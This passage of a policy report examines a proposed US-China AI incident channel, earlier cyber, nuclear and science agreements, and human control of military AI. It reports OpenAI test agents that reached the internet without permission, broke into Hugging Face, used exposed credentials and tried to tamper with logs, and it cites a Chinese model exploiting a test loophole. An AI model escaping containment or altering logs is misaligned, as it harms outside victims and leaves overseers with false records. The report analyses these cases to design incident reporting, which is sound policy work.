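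The Chinese defence ministry described the same meeting as the group's fourth. In its statement, the ministry spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but did not mention the memorandum (Xinhua, *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调*, 2026).

Analysts cited by World Journal think the existing groups can handle sudden close encounters between ships or aircraft, but doubt the groups could handle a nuclear crisis or a serious escalation over Taiwan, the South China Sea or the Korean peninsula. The argument in Washington about scope therefore matters, because a memorandum limited to close encounters would mostly repeat the rules of 2014 and 2015. Another telephone line would add little to the two that already exist.

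It would add more if it included officials senior enough to speak for their governments and covered the crises that could start a war. A promise to acknowledge a call within a fixed time would also be new. No such details have come out, and neither government has published a draft.

Contacts between commanders have improved in the meantime. In late summer General Yang Zhibin, whose command faces Taiwan and the East China Sea, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, at a conference in Canada, the first such meeting in two years. The meeting was useful because the two men would command the forces closest to each other in a crisis over Taiwan, although Yang would presumably still have to wait for instructions from Beijing.

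Paparo, the US Pacific commander, and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, may visit China soon. A Pacific commander last went there in 2015. A visit by Hegseth would be a natural occasion to sign the memorandum. On 13 November, the Chinese defence ministry responded to a question about the reported visits by saying only that the two sides were keeping in touch about exchanges at various levels.

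## What would an AI incident channel have to do?

A power company may detect a break-in on its network long before it knows who is responsible. The intruder could be a foreign state, a criminal using an AI model that anyone can download, or an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory's test. Each calls for a different response, and a government may have only hours to choose one. *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), a newsletter, summarises a wargame on this problem by RAND, an American research institute. In the wargame, a cyberattack crippled US infrastructure and killed dozens of people, and the suspects ranged from China to terrorists to a rogue AI.

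Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel in September without saying how it would work. Two events in 2026 give some idea of what it would have to handle.

### The two incidents of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents began accessing the internet without permission on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

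Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI, the company responsible, until nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two teams made contact.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report, so a faster telephone line would have saved a day at most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several earlier signals. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

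Both companies are based in the United States, so no government had to reassure another. The breach of the health data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, did cross a border. OpenAI acknowledged that breach, according to The Straits Times. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have plenty of reason to suspect one in a similar case.

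The same could happen in the other direction. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that, according to an American security firm, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a closed test environment. It also cites a warning in a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

### A power cut, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing agents and some of them escape onto the internet. They break into a Chinese provincial power operator, perhaps because they expect to find something there that will help with their task. Nobody told them to, and the company hasn't noticed. The times below are invented, and this company reacts much faster than OpenAI did in July.

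| Time | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows | What Washington could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The operator's staff have found intruders in the network that controls its substations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hour 3 | The traffic comes from American data centres and moves too fast for human hackers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hour 4 | A substation has shut down, and a hospital is running on its generator | A Chinese city has had a power cut | Nothing |
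| Hour 5 | Beijing asks through the channel whether the intruders are American | China suspects an American attack | "We have your message and are checking" |
| Hour 10 | The intruders are still active | Military and intelligence agencies deny involvement, and AI companies are checking their systems | "As far as we know, no US agency ordered this. We can't yet rule out an American company" |
| Hour 14 | The operator has cut off the affected network | A company has found that the agents are its own and has shut them down | Whose agents they were, when they stopped and which machines they reached |
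| Day 3 | Chinese investigators have their own record of the intrusion | The company has reconstructed most of what happened | A fuller account, with corrections |

Washington's reply at hour 5 is honest, but Chinese officials could take it for stalling. At hour 10, Washington tells them the same thing it would if it had ordered the attack. Few officials know about secret operations, so the American on duty might sincerely deny one that had taken place.

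By hour 14 the Americans have a good explanation, but Beijing could still have reasons to doubt it. The company may also sell to the Pentagon. Its records may be unreliable, since *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs.

A model's origin does not identify the attacker either. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) describes how Chinese operators used Anthropic's model Claude against 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Anthropic caught the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own platform.

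The most dangerous moment for Washington is hour 10. At OpenAI's July pace, the company would not yet know that its agents were involved, and it would tell the government that it knew of no involvement. If Washington then assured Beijing that no American system had taken part, it would have to retract that about a week later. China might already have retaliated by then, and it would have less reason to believe Washington's next message. Officials therefore need to distinguish "no agency ordered this" from "this did not come from America", because they will rarely be able to promise the second on the first day.

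### What older notification agreements offer

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. A government therefore had to report an incident before it understood what had happened. Each side could also ask the other for information, as Beijing does at hour 5.

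Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* excerpts a 2024 article by Christian Ruhl, who recommended this agreement as a model for AI, partly because it could improve safety without immediately touching on chip export controls. But the superpowers owned the weapons the agreement covered and generally knew where they were. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable inventory of the AI agents its companies are running.

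The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident deals with that problem better. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers both state and private operators, and it applies to accidents that have sent radiation across a border or may do so. The country where the accident happened must report its time, place and nature "forthwith", then add details as it learns them. It may provide information in confidence. China and the United States both belong to the convention, so they have already accepted these duties for nuclear accidents.

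Other countries can detect a radiation leak that a government hides, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. Tracing an AI agent to its owner is much harder, so a government would find it easier to stay quiet about an AI incident.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, provide an organisation to carry out the written duty. Staff work around the clock and exchange messages in set formats. Most messages are routine, such as notices of planned missile launches, so the staff know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like.

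Serious AI incidents may be too rare to keep a channel in regular use. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes formal notice of a particular incident from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. That continuous exchange could keep the channel in use between incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

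### What should count as an incident?

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, presents provisional recommendations from IAPS, an AI policy research group. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response.

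The substation failure at hour 4 would qualify. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't, because the agents took private code and credentials but put nobody in physical danger. The power operator's situation at hour 3 is doubtful too, although a warning would help most at that point.

American state laws have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under these laws. They object that officials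 need a report to find out how serious an incident was, so the law shouldn't make the duty to report depend on already knowing that.

A better rule for the channel would borrow from the 1971 and 1986 agreements. Each government would have to notify the other when an AI system from its country had entered or disrupted a system in the other country without its authorization, or when that seemed likely. The amount of harm would determine how urgent the notice was. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* uses a five-level scale for harm but also treats some near misses as grounds for an alert.

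In his November speech, as the Azerbaijani news agency Report relayed it, Bessent tied each side's notices to incidents involving its own models. Open-weight models don't fit this rule neatly, because once Moonshot has published a model's weights, a criminal in a third country can use it in an attack without Moonshot or Beijing knowing. Whichever government first sees such an attack should be able to report it, whoever made the model.

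Karson and Koh would have the channel cover misuse by non-state actors and the theft of models, and leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels. That exclusion is sensible because a dispute over blame could quickly crowd out everything else. But it can apply only after somebody has worked out that the act was hostile, which nobody has done at hour 5.

### Who should answer, and how soon?

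Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American side of the channel, with support from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, would handle the Chinese side. Each side would then have both diplomats and people who understand the technology.

The American nuclear centre has a similar arrangement, with a State Department official as director and a military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts for AI because political quarrels are more likely to disrupt channels run by the military. That is a reasonable conclusion, since calls went unanswered in past crises.

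Whoever receives a message must also pass it to the people who are about to act on what they see. Norway told Moscow about a research rocket launch weeks before it took place in January 1995, but the notice never reached Russian radar crews. They mistook the rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

A warning about AI agents could get lost in the same way. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China's internet regulator, industry and science ministries, state planning agency and others share oversight of AI.

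The existing telephone link between the defence ministries is too slow. A call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh, and the emergency in the example is over within 14 hours. Governments could realistically meet a deadline of one hour to acknowledge a message and a few hours to send a first notice after learning about an incident. Both can be done before anyone knows the cause, provided duty officers have permission to reply on their own.

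### Evidence that the other side can check

A government can easily blame an accident even when that is false, so the message should not change the recipient's mind very much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate American attack at 40% before any message arrives. It expects an innocent US government to blame an accident 90% of the time and a guilty one to do so 60% of the time. Hearing the explanation lowers Beijing's estimate only to 31%.

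Suppose Washington also lists every machine the agents reached and gives the minute when the company will shut the agents down. A guilty government would lose its foothold in the network by doing this, so Beijing might expect a guilty government to do it only 10% of the time. If an innocent government would still do it 90% of the time, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is guilty falls to about 7%.

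The useful evidence is therefore whatever the victim can test on its own network. Chinese engineers can see whether the traffic stops at the promised minute. They can also check the listed machines, including any where they had not yet found an intruder. But they would have to take the company's internal logs on trust.

None of this proves what anyone intended. An attacker might give up one foothold and keep another, so Chinese engineers would still need to search the rest of the network.

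This kind of evidence also reveals few secrets, because it mostly describes the victim's own computers. An unpatched software flaw is harder to share, because Chinese intelligence could use a full description to exploit the flaw elsewhere. But if Washington says nothing, the power operator stays exposed. A reasonable compromise is to name the affected product at once, so the operator can disconnect it, and send the details when the manufacturer has a fix.

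In a first notice, the senders should also state what they don't yet know. On 28 July, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI said that during the same incident its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. A government that had promised on 21 July that only Hugging Face was affected would have been wrong.

Later notices could draw on a proper investigation. METR, a non-profit that helped examine the July attack, wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company can't realistically be expected to give Chinese officials that access, but an outside investigator could answer a few narrow questions first, so that both governments get basic facts sooner.

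### Do companies have to report first?

The channel depends on what companies tell their governments. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. A separate government task force is developing ways to report incidents but cannot enforce them. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

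China has more authority over its companies but may not have enough expertise in the right places. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, another version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that many of the best Chinese specialists work at private research institutes. These institutes can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

Karson and Koh argue that the two governments should start building the channel before reporting systems mature, because that may take too long. They are right about a basic version of the channel, because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers and an official who receives a question from Beijing can telephone all of them the same day.

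But such a channel would work only after the victim had noticed an intrusion and asked about it. To send warnings earlier, Washington would need a law requiring companies to report incidents quickly and in confidence. Even a strict law wouldn't have produced a warning during the July attack, because OpenAI hadn't yet connected its agents with the break-in. Companies would also have to monitor their agents closely enough to know when one had escaped.

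### Could an admission backfire?

If Washington admitted that American AI agents had blacked out part of a Chinese city, Beijing could demand compensation, publicise the failure or respond in kind, so a nervous official might prefer to say nothing. Silence makes sense only if the victim will never find out, and victims can find out first, as Hugging Face did when it found its intruders before OpenAI did. In the blackout example, China already suspects the United States, and an accident is the explanation least likely to provoke retaliation.

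The two governments could also agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. The 1986 convention covers notification and leaves compensation to other law.

The objection is much stronger when the victim has noticed nothing. A government would then be revealing an embarrassing secret in return for some goodwill, and many such intrusions would probably go unreported whatever the rules said.

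A government that attacked a power grid could already use an ambassador to claim it was an accident, but a trusted channel might make the lie more persuasive. The best protection is a rule that a notice never obliges the recipient to pause its defences or its own investigation. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose after each incident would also help, because the sender's specialists would have to defend its account weeks later against evidence from the victim's network. They would find it very hard to explain a second supposed accident at another target useful to their government.

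Beijing also might not send warnings of its own. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that after a major incident it would close itself off rather than share what happened. China has prepared somewhat since then. Karson and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but a plan for responding at home doesn't commit China to informing other countries.

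China probably won't tell the United States about AI accidents that stay inside China. It is more likely to answer questions if Chinese AI agents turn up in an American power company's systems, because the Americans would already be able to see the intrusion and China would want to convince them that nobody had ordered an attack.

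## What do earlier cyber, nuclear and science agreements show about durability?

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science agreement in January 1979 that ran for 45 years before it first lapsed. Arms control talks that opened in November 2023 ended after one round. The AI dialogue and the incident channel could endure or end early.

The nearest precedent for US-China AI safety arrangements is the cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. It too dealt with software, private companies and acts that are hard to trace to a government. By then, private security firms had been counting Chinese break-ins for years, so there is unusually good evidence of what happened after the agreement.

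### What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

Under the deal, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). The ban applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China Daily (2015) published the same promise in Beijing's version, so the two governments' public accounts of it matched. On the scale used for the 2026 promises, the promise was a rule of conduct.

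The rule did not ban ordinary spying by either country. That summer the US government had disclosed that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and American officials blamed China. The rule would not have banned that theft, because the records were useful to an intelligence service rather than a company.

The word "knowingly" created another gap, because a hacker working without the government's knowledge would not put China in breach. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee what every individual did in a country of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood.

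Each government also claimed that it was already keeping the rule. Obama said that the United States did not steal business secrets for commercial gain, and Xi said much the same about China during his visit. Formally, neither leader gave up anything. But the US government believed that China was stealing on a huge scale and expected the promise to change China's behaviour. Nobody expected the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons to have that kind of effect.

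The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had replied, and a hotline would let officials escalate stalled cases. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security chaired the talks for the United States, and China promised to appoint an official of ministerial rank. The people in charge of the talks therefore also ran the agencies that would have to act, unlike the diplomats and policy staff who led the AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

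### The threat of sanctions

China agreed after more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybersecurity high on agenda at US-Chinese talks*. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing him to freeze the property of foreign hackers and those who profited from their thefts. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

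Nine days before the deal, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent his senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. Even so, as Xi's visit began, Obama's aides said a formal agreement was unlikely.

Obama kept the threat of sanctions after reaching the deal on hacking with Xi. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he asked beside Xi, in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He said he could still sanction hackers for what they had done before or after the deal. Xi warned against politicising the issue and said that Washington should raise its concerns through existing channels.

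### Did Chinese hacking fall?

Suspected Chinese hacking fell a great deal, but most of the evidence comes from one company. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security firm FireEye, covers 72 hacking groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and June 2016, FireEye counted 262 cases in which these groups broke into a network, 182 of them in the United States and the other 80 across 25 countries.

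FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The finding is more believable because FireEye sells protection against hackers and has little commercial reason to report a collapse in hacking.

The size of the fall is uncertain, though. The monthly chart shows "active" intrusions, so a hacker who stayed in a network for a year presumably counts in twelve months. Part of the decline could therefore come from victims expelling intruders sooner. The counts for the last few months are also probably too low, because FireEye published them in June 2016 and companies often took months to discover a break-in. And the firm could count only the intrusions it learned of through its customers and its own equipment.

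The number of Chinese hacking groups is weaker evidence. FCW contrasts 13 groups active after the deal with the 60 or 70 that FireEye tracked in 2013, but the 13 include only those that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Other Chinese groups were active in Russia and elsewhere in Asia at the time.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their deal. The numbers fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thinks Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. The agreement came too late to have caused these falls, but it may have helped to keep the numbers down.

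### Rival explanations for the fall

The timing of the decline fits well with American pressure as a cause, since it began within weeks of the charges against the five officers. FireEye thinks many Americans doubted the charges would achieve anything, but that Beijing took them much more seriously. Public exposure probably helped too. In February 2013 the firm had traced years of corporate theft to a single Chinese military unit, and the reports that followed made it easier for Washington to confront China openly.

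Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was centralising control of the armed forces, and his anti-corruption campaign was aimed partly at officials who used state resources for private gain, as military hackers did when they stole designs for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, and a reorganisation on that scale would have disrupted their work regardless of what he had promised Obama.

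Another possibility is that the hackers changed targets. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky described a flurry of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea, according to Reuters (2016). One group seemed to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian diplomats. Such a shift would help American companies, but it would not show that China had given up commercial theft. The promise also covered victims outside the United States, so stealing a Japanese company's designs for a Chinese competitor would have broken it too.

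The hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and still successful. After a 2014 report exposed one group's main tool, the group replaced it with others, including some it had built to avoid detection.

FireEye saw no sign that the groups had changed their methods together. One kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped breaking into American organisations and moved on to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using servers in the United States. This is evidence that Xi did not give a single order that every group obeyed, but it is weak evidence, because hackers who stopped when ordered to would leave no new methods to study.

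The threat of sanctions and Xi's reforms probably caused most of the change in China's behavior. The agreement then let Beijing take diplomatic credit for a change it was already making. It was still worth having because it gave Washington a standard to hold China to, and because G20 leaders endorsed almost the same rule in November 2015.

### How the cyber agreement broke down

In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). The ministers met as planned, and in October 2017 the Trump administration reaffirmed the 2015 commitments at a new version of the dialogue.

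Five months later the administration said that China had broken them. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative reported that China was still hacking American firms for their trade secrets, as it had for more than a decade. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations called this the first official statement that the agreement was not holding. Until then, officials had said only that China was exploiting a "gray area".

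That grey area came from the condition about intent. Hackers who steal navigation software may want it for a missile, a commercial product or both. FireEye admitted that it could not always tell military from commercial spying without knowing how the thieves used the data. Its list of break-ins from late 2015 and early 2016 describes stolen passwords, hidden ways back into networks and, in two cases, files that the hackers had collected for removal, but it does not confirm that any business files left a network after the deal.

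The American finding also has weaknesses. The report gave no specifics about the cases after 2015, as CyberScoop noted, and it came out as Trump was announcing tariffs on Chinese goods, which it helped to justify. More detailed evidence came in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that managed other firms' computer systems. The department said the campaign had continued into 2018. China denied the accusations.

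Neither government formally ended the 2015 espionage agreement. In July 2018 the State Department was still "monitoring" whether China kept it and might seek more talks (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By then the tariffs had started in response to many complaints about Chinese trade, including subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, so China could not have avoided them by stopping the hacking alone. It therefore had much less to gain from restraint than in 2015, when it could hope that good behaviour would prevent sanctions.

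### Nuclear laboratories

In the mid-1990s the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons began working with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's. Much of the joint work was about protecting nuclear material from theft. This requires locks, cameras and sensors around plutonium and enriched uranium, and records exact enough to show if any is missing. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated such a system at a civilian research institute outside Beijing. The scientists also discussed how to detect secret nuclear tests. Both countries had recently signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, though neither has ratified it.

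The programme ended in 1999. On 25 May a US House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information about America's most advanced warheads. The report described contacts between laboratory scientists as one way China gathered secrets. Scholars at Stanford University disputed many of its conclusions, and no public evidence links the programme's work on guarding nuclear material to the loss of a weapon design. But after the Cox Report few American officials would defend visits by Chinese weapons scientists, and Congress tightened the rules for foreign visitors to the laboratories.

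China had also lost interest after the Belgrade embassy bombing, less than three weeks before the Cox Report, so it is impossible to say how long the programme would have lasted if the report had been the only problem.

Cooperation resumed slowly, with a different Chinese partner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, both governments worried more about terrorists obtaining nuclear material. From 2004 the US Department of Energy worked with the China Atomic Energy Authority, a civilian body. In 2011 the two agreed to build a training centre for nuclear security, which opened on the outskirts of Beijing in March 2016. China paid for the building, and the United States supplied equipment and expertise.

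The centre resumed the most useful part of the old programme, but only 17 years after the programme ended. It did not restore the link between the two countries' warhead designers, which had made the exchanges unusual and had also caused the suspicion.

### Arms control talks, 2023–2024

On 6 November 2023, officials from the US State Department and China's foreign ministry met in Washington for the first nuclear arms control talks in almost five years. The Americans wanted China to explain its growing arsenal and consider simple steps to reduce risk, such as announcing missile launches in advance. They later complained that China had not given them a substantive answer.

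The fact sheet from Xi's 2015 visit listed advance notice of missile launches as an American priority for the next addition to the military memoranda, but the two countries never completed it. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, though it was not obliged to.

The second round of talks never took place. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was holding off because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. A month earlier Washington had approved a sale of drones and missiles worth about $360 million.

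Taiwan was probably only part of the reason China suspended the talks. The United States has sold weapons to the island for decades, so both governments knew when they opened the talks that another sale would follow. China also had little to gain from the talks, since the Americans mainly wanted more openness and China's smaller arsenal depends on secrecy. Suspending them let Beijing protest over Taiwan while giving up almost nothing.

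Some nuclear diplomacy continued despite the suspension, though. Four months later, while the talks were still suspended, Xi agreed to the Lima statement. Beijing can evidently punish Washington in one forum while agreeing with it in another. The arms control talks did not resume under Biden. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks, but that is a different arrangement, which includes Russia.

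### The science and technology agreement

The 1979 science agreement was among the first the two governments signed after establishing diplomatic relations. It sets general terms for joint projects between American agencies and Chinese ministries, but contains no research plan. Projects under the agreement have studied influenza, earthquakes, air pollution and farming. The best-known result came from a 1990s trial of almost 250,000 Chinese women, which showed that taking folic acid around the start of pregnancy prevents many serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

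The two governments usually renewed their science agreement every five years. It survived the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the trade war of Trump's first term. But in 2023, Republican members of Congress urged the State Department to let it expire, arguing that China used joint research to strengthen its armed forces. One of their examples was a weather project that had launched instrument balloons, a sensitive subject since the balloon crisis that February.

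The Biden administration extended the US-China science and technology agreement twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated new terms. The talks outlasted the second extension, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a new version that runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

The renewed US-China science and technology agreement covers much less than the old one. It applies only to basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so American and Chinese agencies cannot use it for joint work on AI safety. It adds rules on researchers' safety and on data sharing, because American scientists had complained that China withheld results. It also adds a way to settle disputes and lets either side withdraw if the other breaks its commitments. These changes answered enough of the critics'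 objections for a departing administration to sign.

### Comparing the precedents

The table adds the main military agreements, whose crises and interruptions the account of the hotlines has already described.

| Arrangement | What the two sides promised | Could each see whether the other complied? | What broke or interrupted it | How long it lasted | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology agreement, 1979 | Joint research and shared data | Mostly, since each knew what data it received | American fears about security and unequal benefits | 45 years | Yes, after three and a half months, in narrower form |
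| Nuclear laboratory exchanges, mid-1990s | Joint work on guarding nuclear material | Yes for the joint work, no for China's own stocks | The Cox Report and the Belgrade bombing, 1999 | About five years | Partly, from 2004, with a civilian partner |
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | A secure line between the leaders | Yes, when one of them called | Jiang Zemin took no call for a week in 1999 | The line remains | Yes, within days |
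| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air | Yes | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | 24 years, with gaps | Yes, in April 2024 |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | A secure line between the ministries | Yes, when one of them called | Unanswered or refused calls in 2022 and 2023 | The line remains | Yes, after the Woodside summit |
| Memorandum on notifying military activities, 2014 | Voluntary notice of major activities | Only after an unannounced activity came to light | No known break | Still in force | Not applicable |
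| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014 | Safe distances and no threatening manoeuvres | Yes, though the two sides disagreed about blame | More than 180 risky interceptions by the American count, 2021–2023 | Still in force | Behaviour improved after Woodside |
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | No hacking for commercial gain | Partly: break-ins were visible, their purpose often was not | Continued theft, by the American account | About two and a half years | No |
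| Arms control talks, 2023 | Further discussion | Yes | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Eight months and one round | Not under Biden |

How long an arrangement lasted is a poor measure of its value. The two telephone lines have survived partly because a line continues to exist even if calls go unanswered. The notification memorandum has no known violations, but its commitments are voluntary and therefore hard to violate. The cyber agreement was much shorter-lived but may have done more good, since China agreed to something that Washington thought it would not otherwise do.

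Being able to see whether each side complied did not protect an arrangement. Beijing cancels meetings partly because everyone can see the cancellation, which makes its message clear. Secret hacking is useless as a protest, so a government that dislikes a ban on it is more likely to stay in the agreement and cheat. Talks on AI could be cancelled in the same way, and rules about what AI systems may do could be broken in secret. Better monitoring would help only with the secret violations.

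The two governments also tended to break off cooperation for different reasons. Beijing usually did so in protest, most often over Taiwan. Washington more often objected that China was stealing secrets or benefiting more than the United States, and the pressure sometimes came mainly from Congress. An AI dialogue that exchanges technical information could be broken off for either kind of reason.

Some arrangements survived because the two sides removed the parts that had caused trouble. They resumed nuclear work without the weapons designers and renewed the science agreement without the sensitive technologies. Both arrangements also had support from agencies that wanted particular projects to continue, which the arms control talks lacked. For AI, a narrow exchange on a topic like reporting escaped agents would have a better chance of lasting than one that required either side to describe its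 best models. But the narrower science agreement excluded AI altogether, so this method can also remove the subject that most needs discussion.

Arrangements resumed most easily when leaders wanted better relations and officials had something ready to use. The maritime talks had an agenda, regular participants and a text that neither side needed to renegotiate, so they could restart within months of the Woodside summit. The laboratory programme had lost its political support in Washington, and a replacement took years to arrange.

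Nine cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not independent. All nine involve the same two governments, and one bad period can interrupt several at once. The crisis of May 1999 disrupted both the laboratories and the leaders' hotline. The hostility of 2021 to 2023 disrupted the maritime talks, the defence telephone link and the rules for encounters. These two periods account for five of the eight interruptions in the table.

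The general state of US-China relations, rather than the design of the agreements, could explain most of the pattern. The evidence that narrower agreements are more durable comes only from the nuclear security centre and the science agreement, and the new version of the science agreement has not yet reached its first renewal.

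## Can the two militaries be held to human control of AI?

A president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, a commander decides when to start an operation, and a drone operator decides whether to fire at a particular truck. AI can play a part in all three decisions, and a promise to keep people in charge of one does not cover the others. The Lima statement of 2024 covers only the president's decision. By Bessent's account, the November 2026 understanding extends to the commander's decision, and his broadest wording would also cover the drone operator's.

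### What each promise would still permit

Suppose an AI system searches hours of drone video and recommends 50 vehicles to attack, and an officer approves the list. In a second case, an operator sends a drone to attack a column of tanks, but the enemy jams the radio link, so the drone chooses a tank by itself and hits it. The table compares these cases with the promises, using Bessent's words as quoted by The Straits Times.

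| Promise | Launching nuclear weapons | Starting a major operation | Officer approves the AI's target list | Jammed drone picks its own tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement | A person must control the decision | Not covered | Permitted | Permitted |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" without a human | A person must be involved | A person must be involved | Permitted | Permitted, if a person launched the operation |
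| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" | A person must be involved | A person must be involved | Permitted, because the officer is involved | Doubtful |

A person can be "involved" without being in control. An officer who glances at a list before approving it is involved. Even the jammed drone might meet this standard because a person sent it, although nobody chose the tank it hit.

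The Lima statement is also narrower than earlier US policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover much of the warning and intelligence work that the Lima statement leaves out.

### American rules

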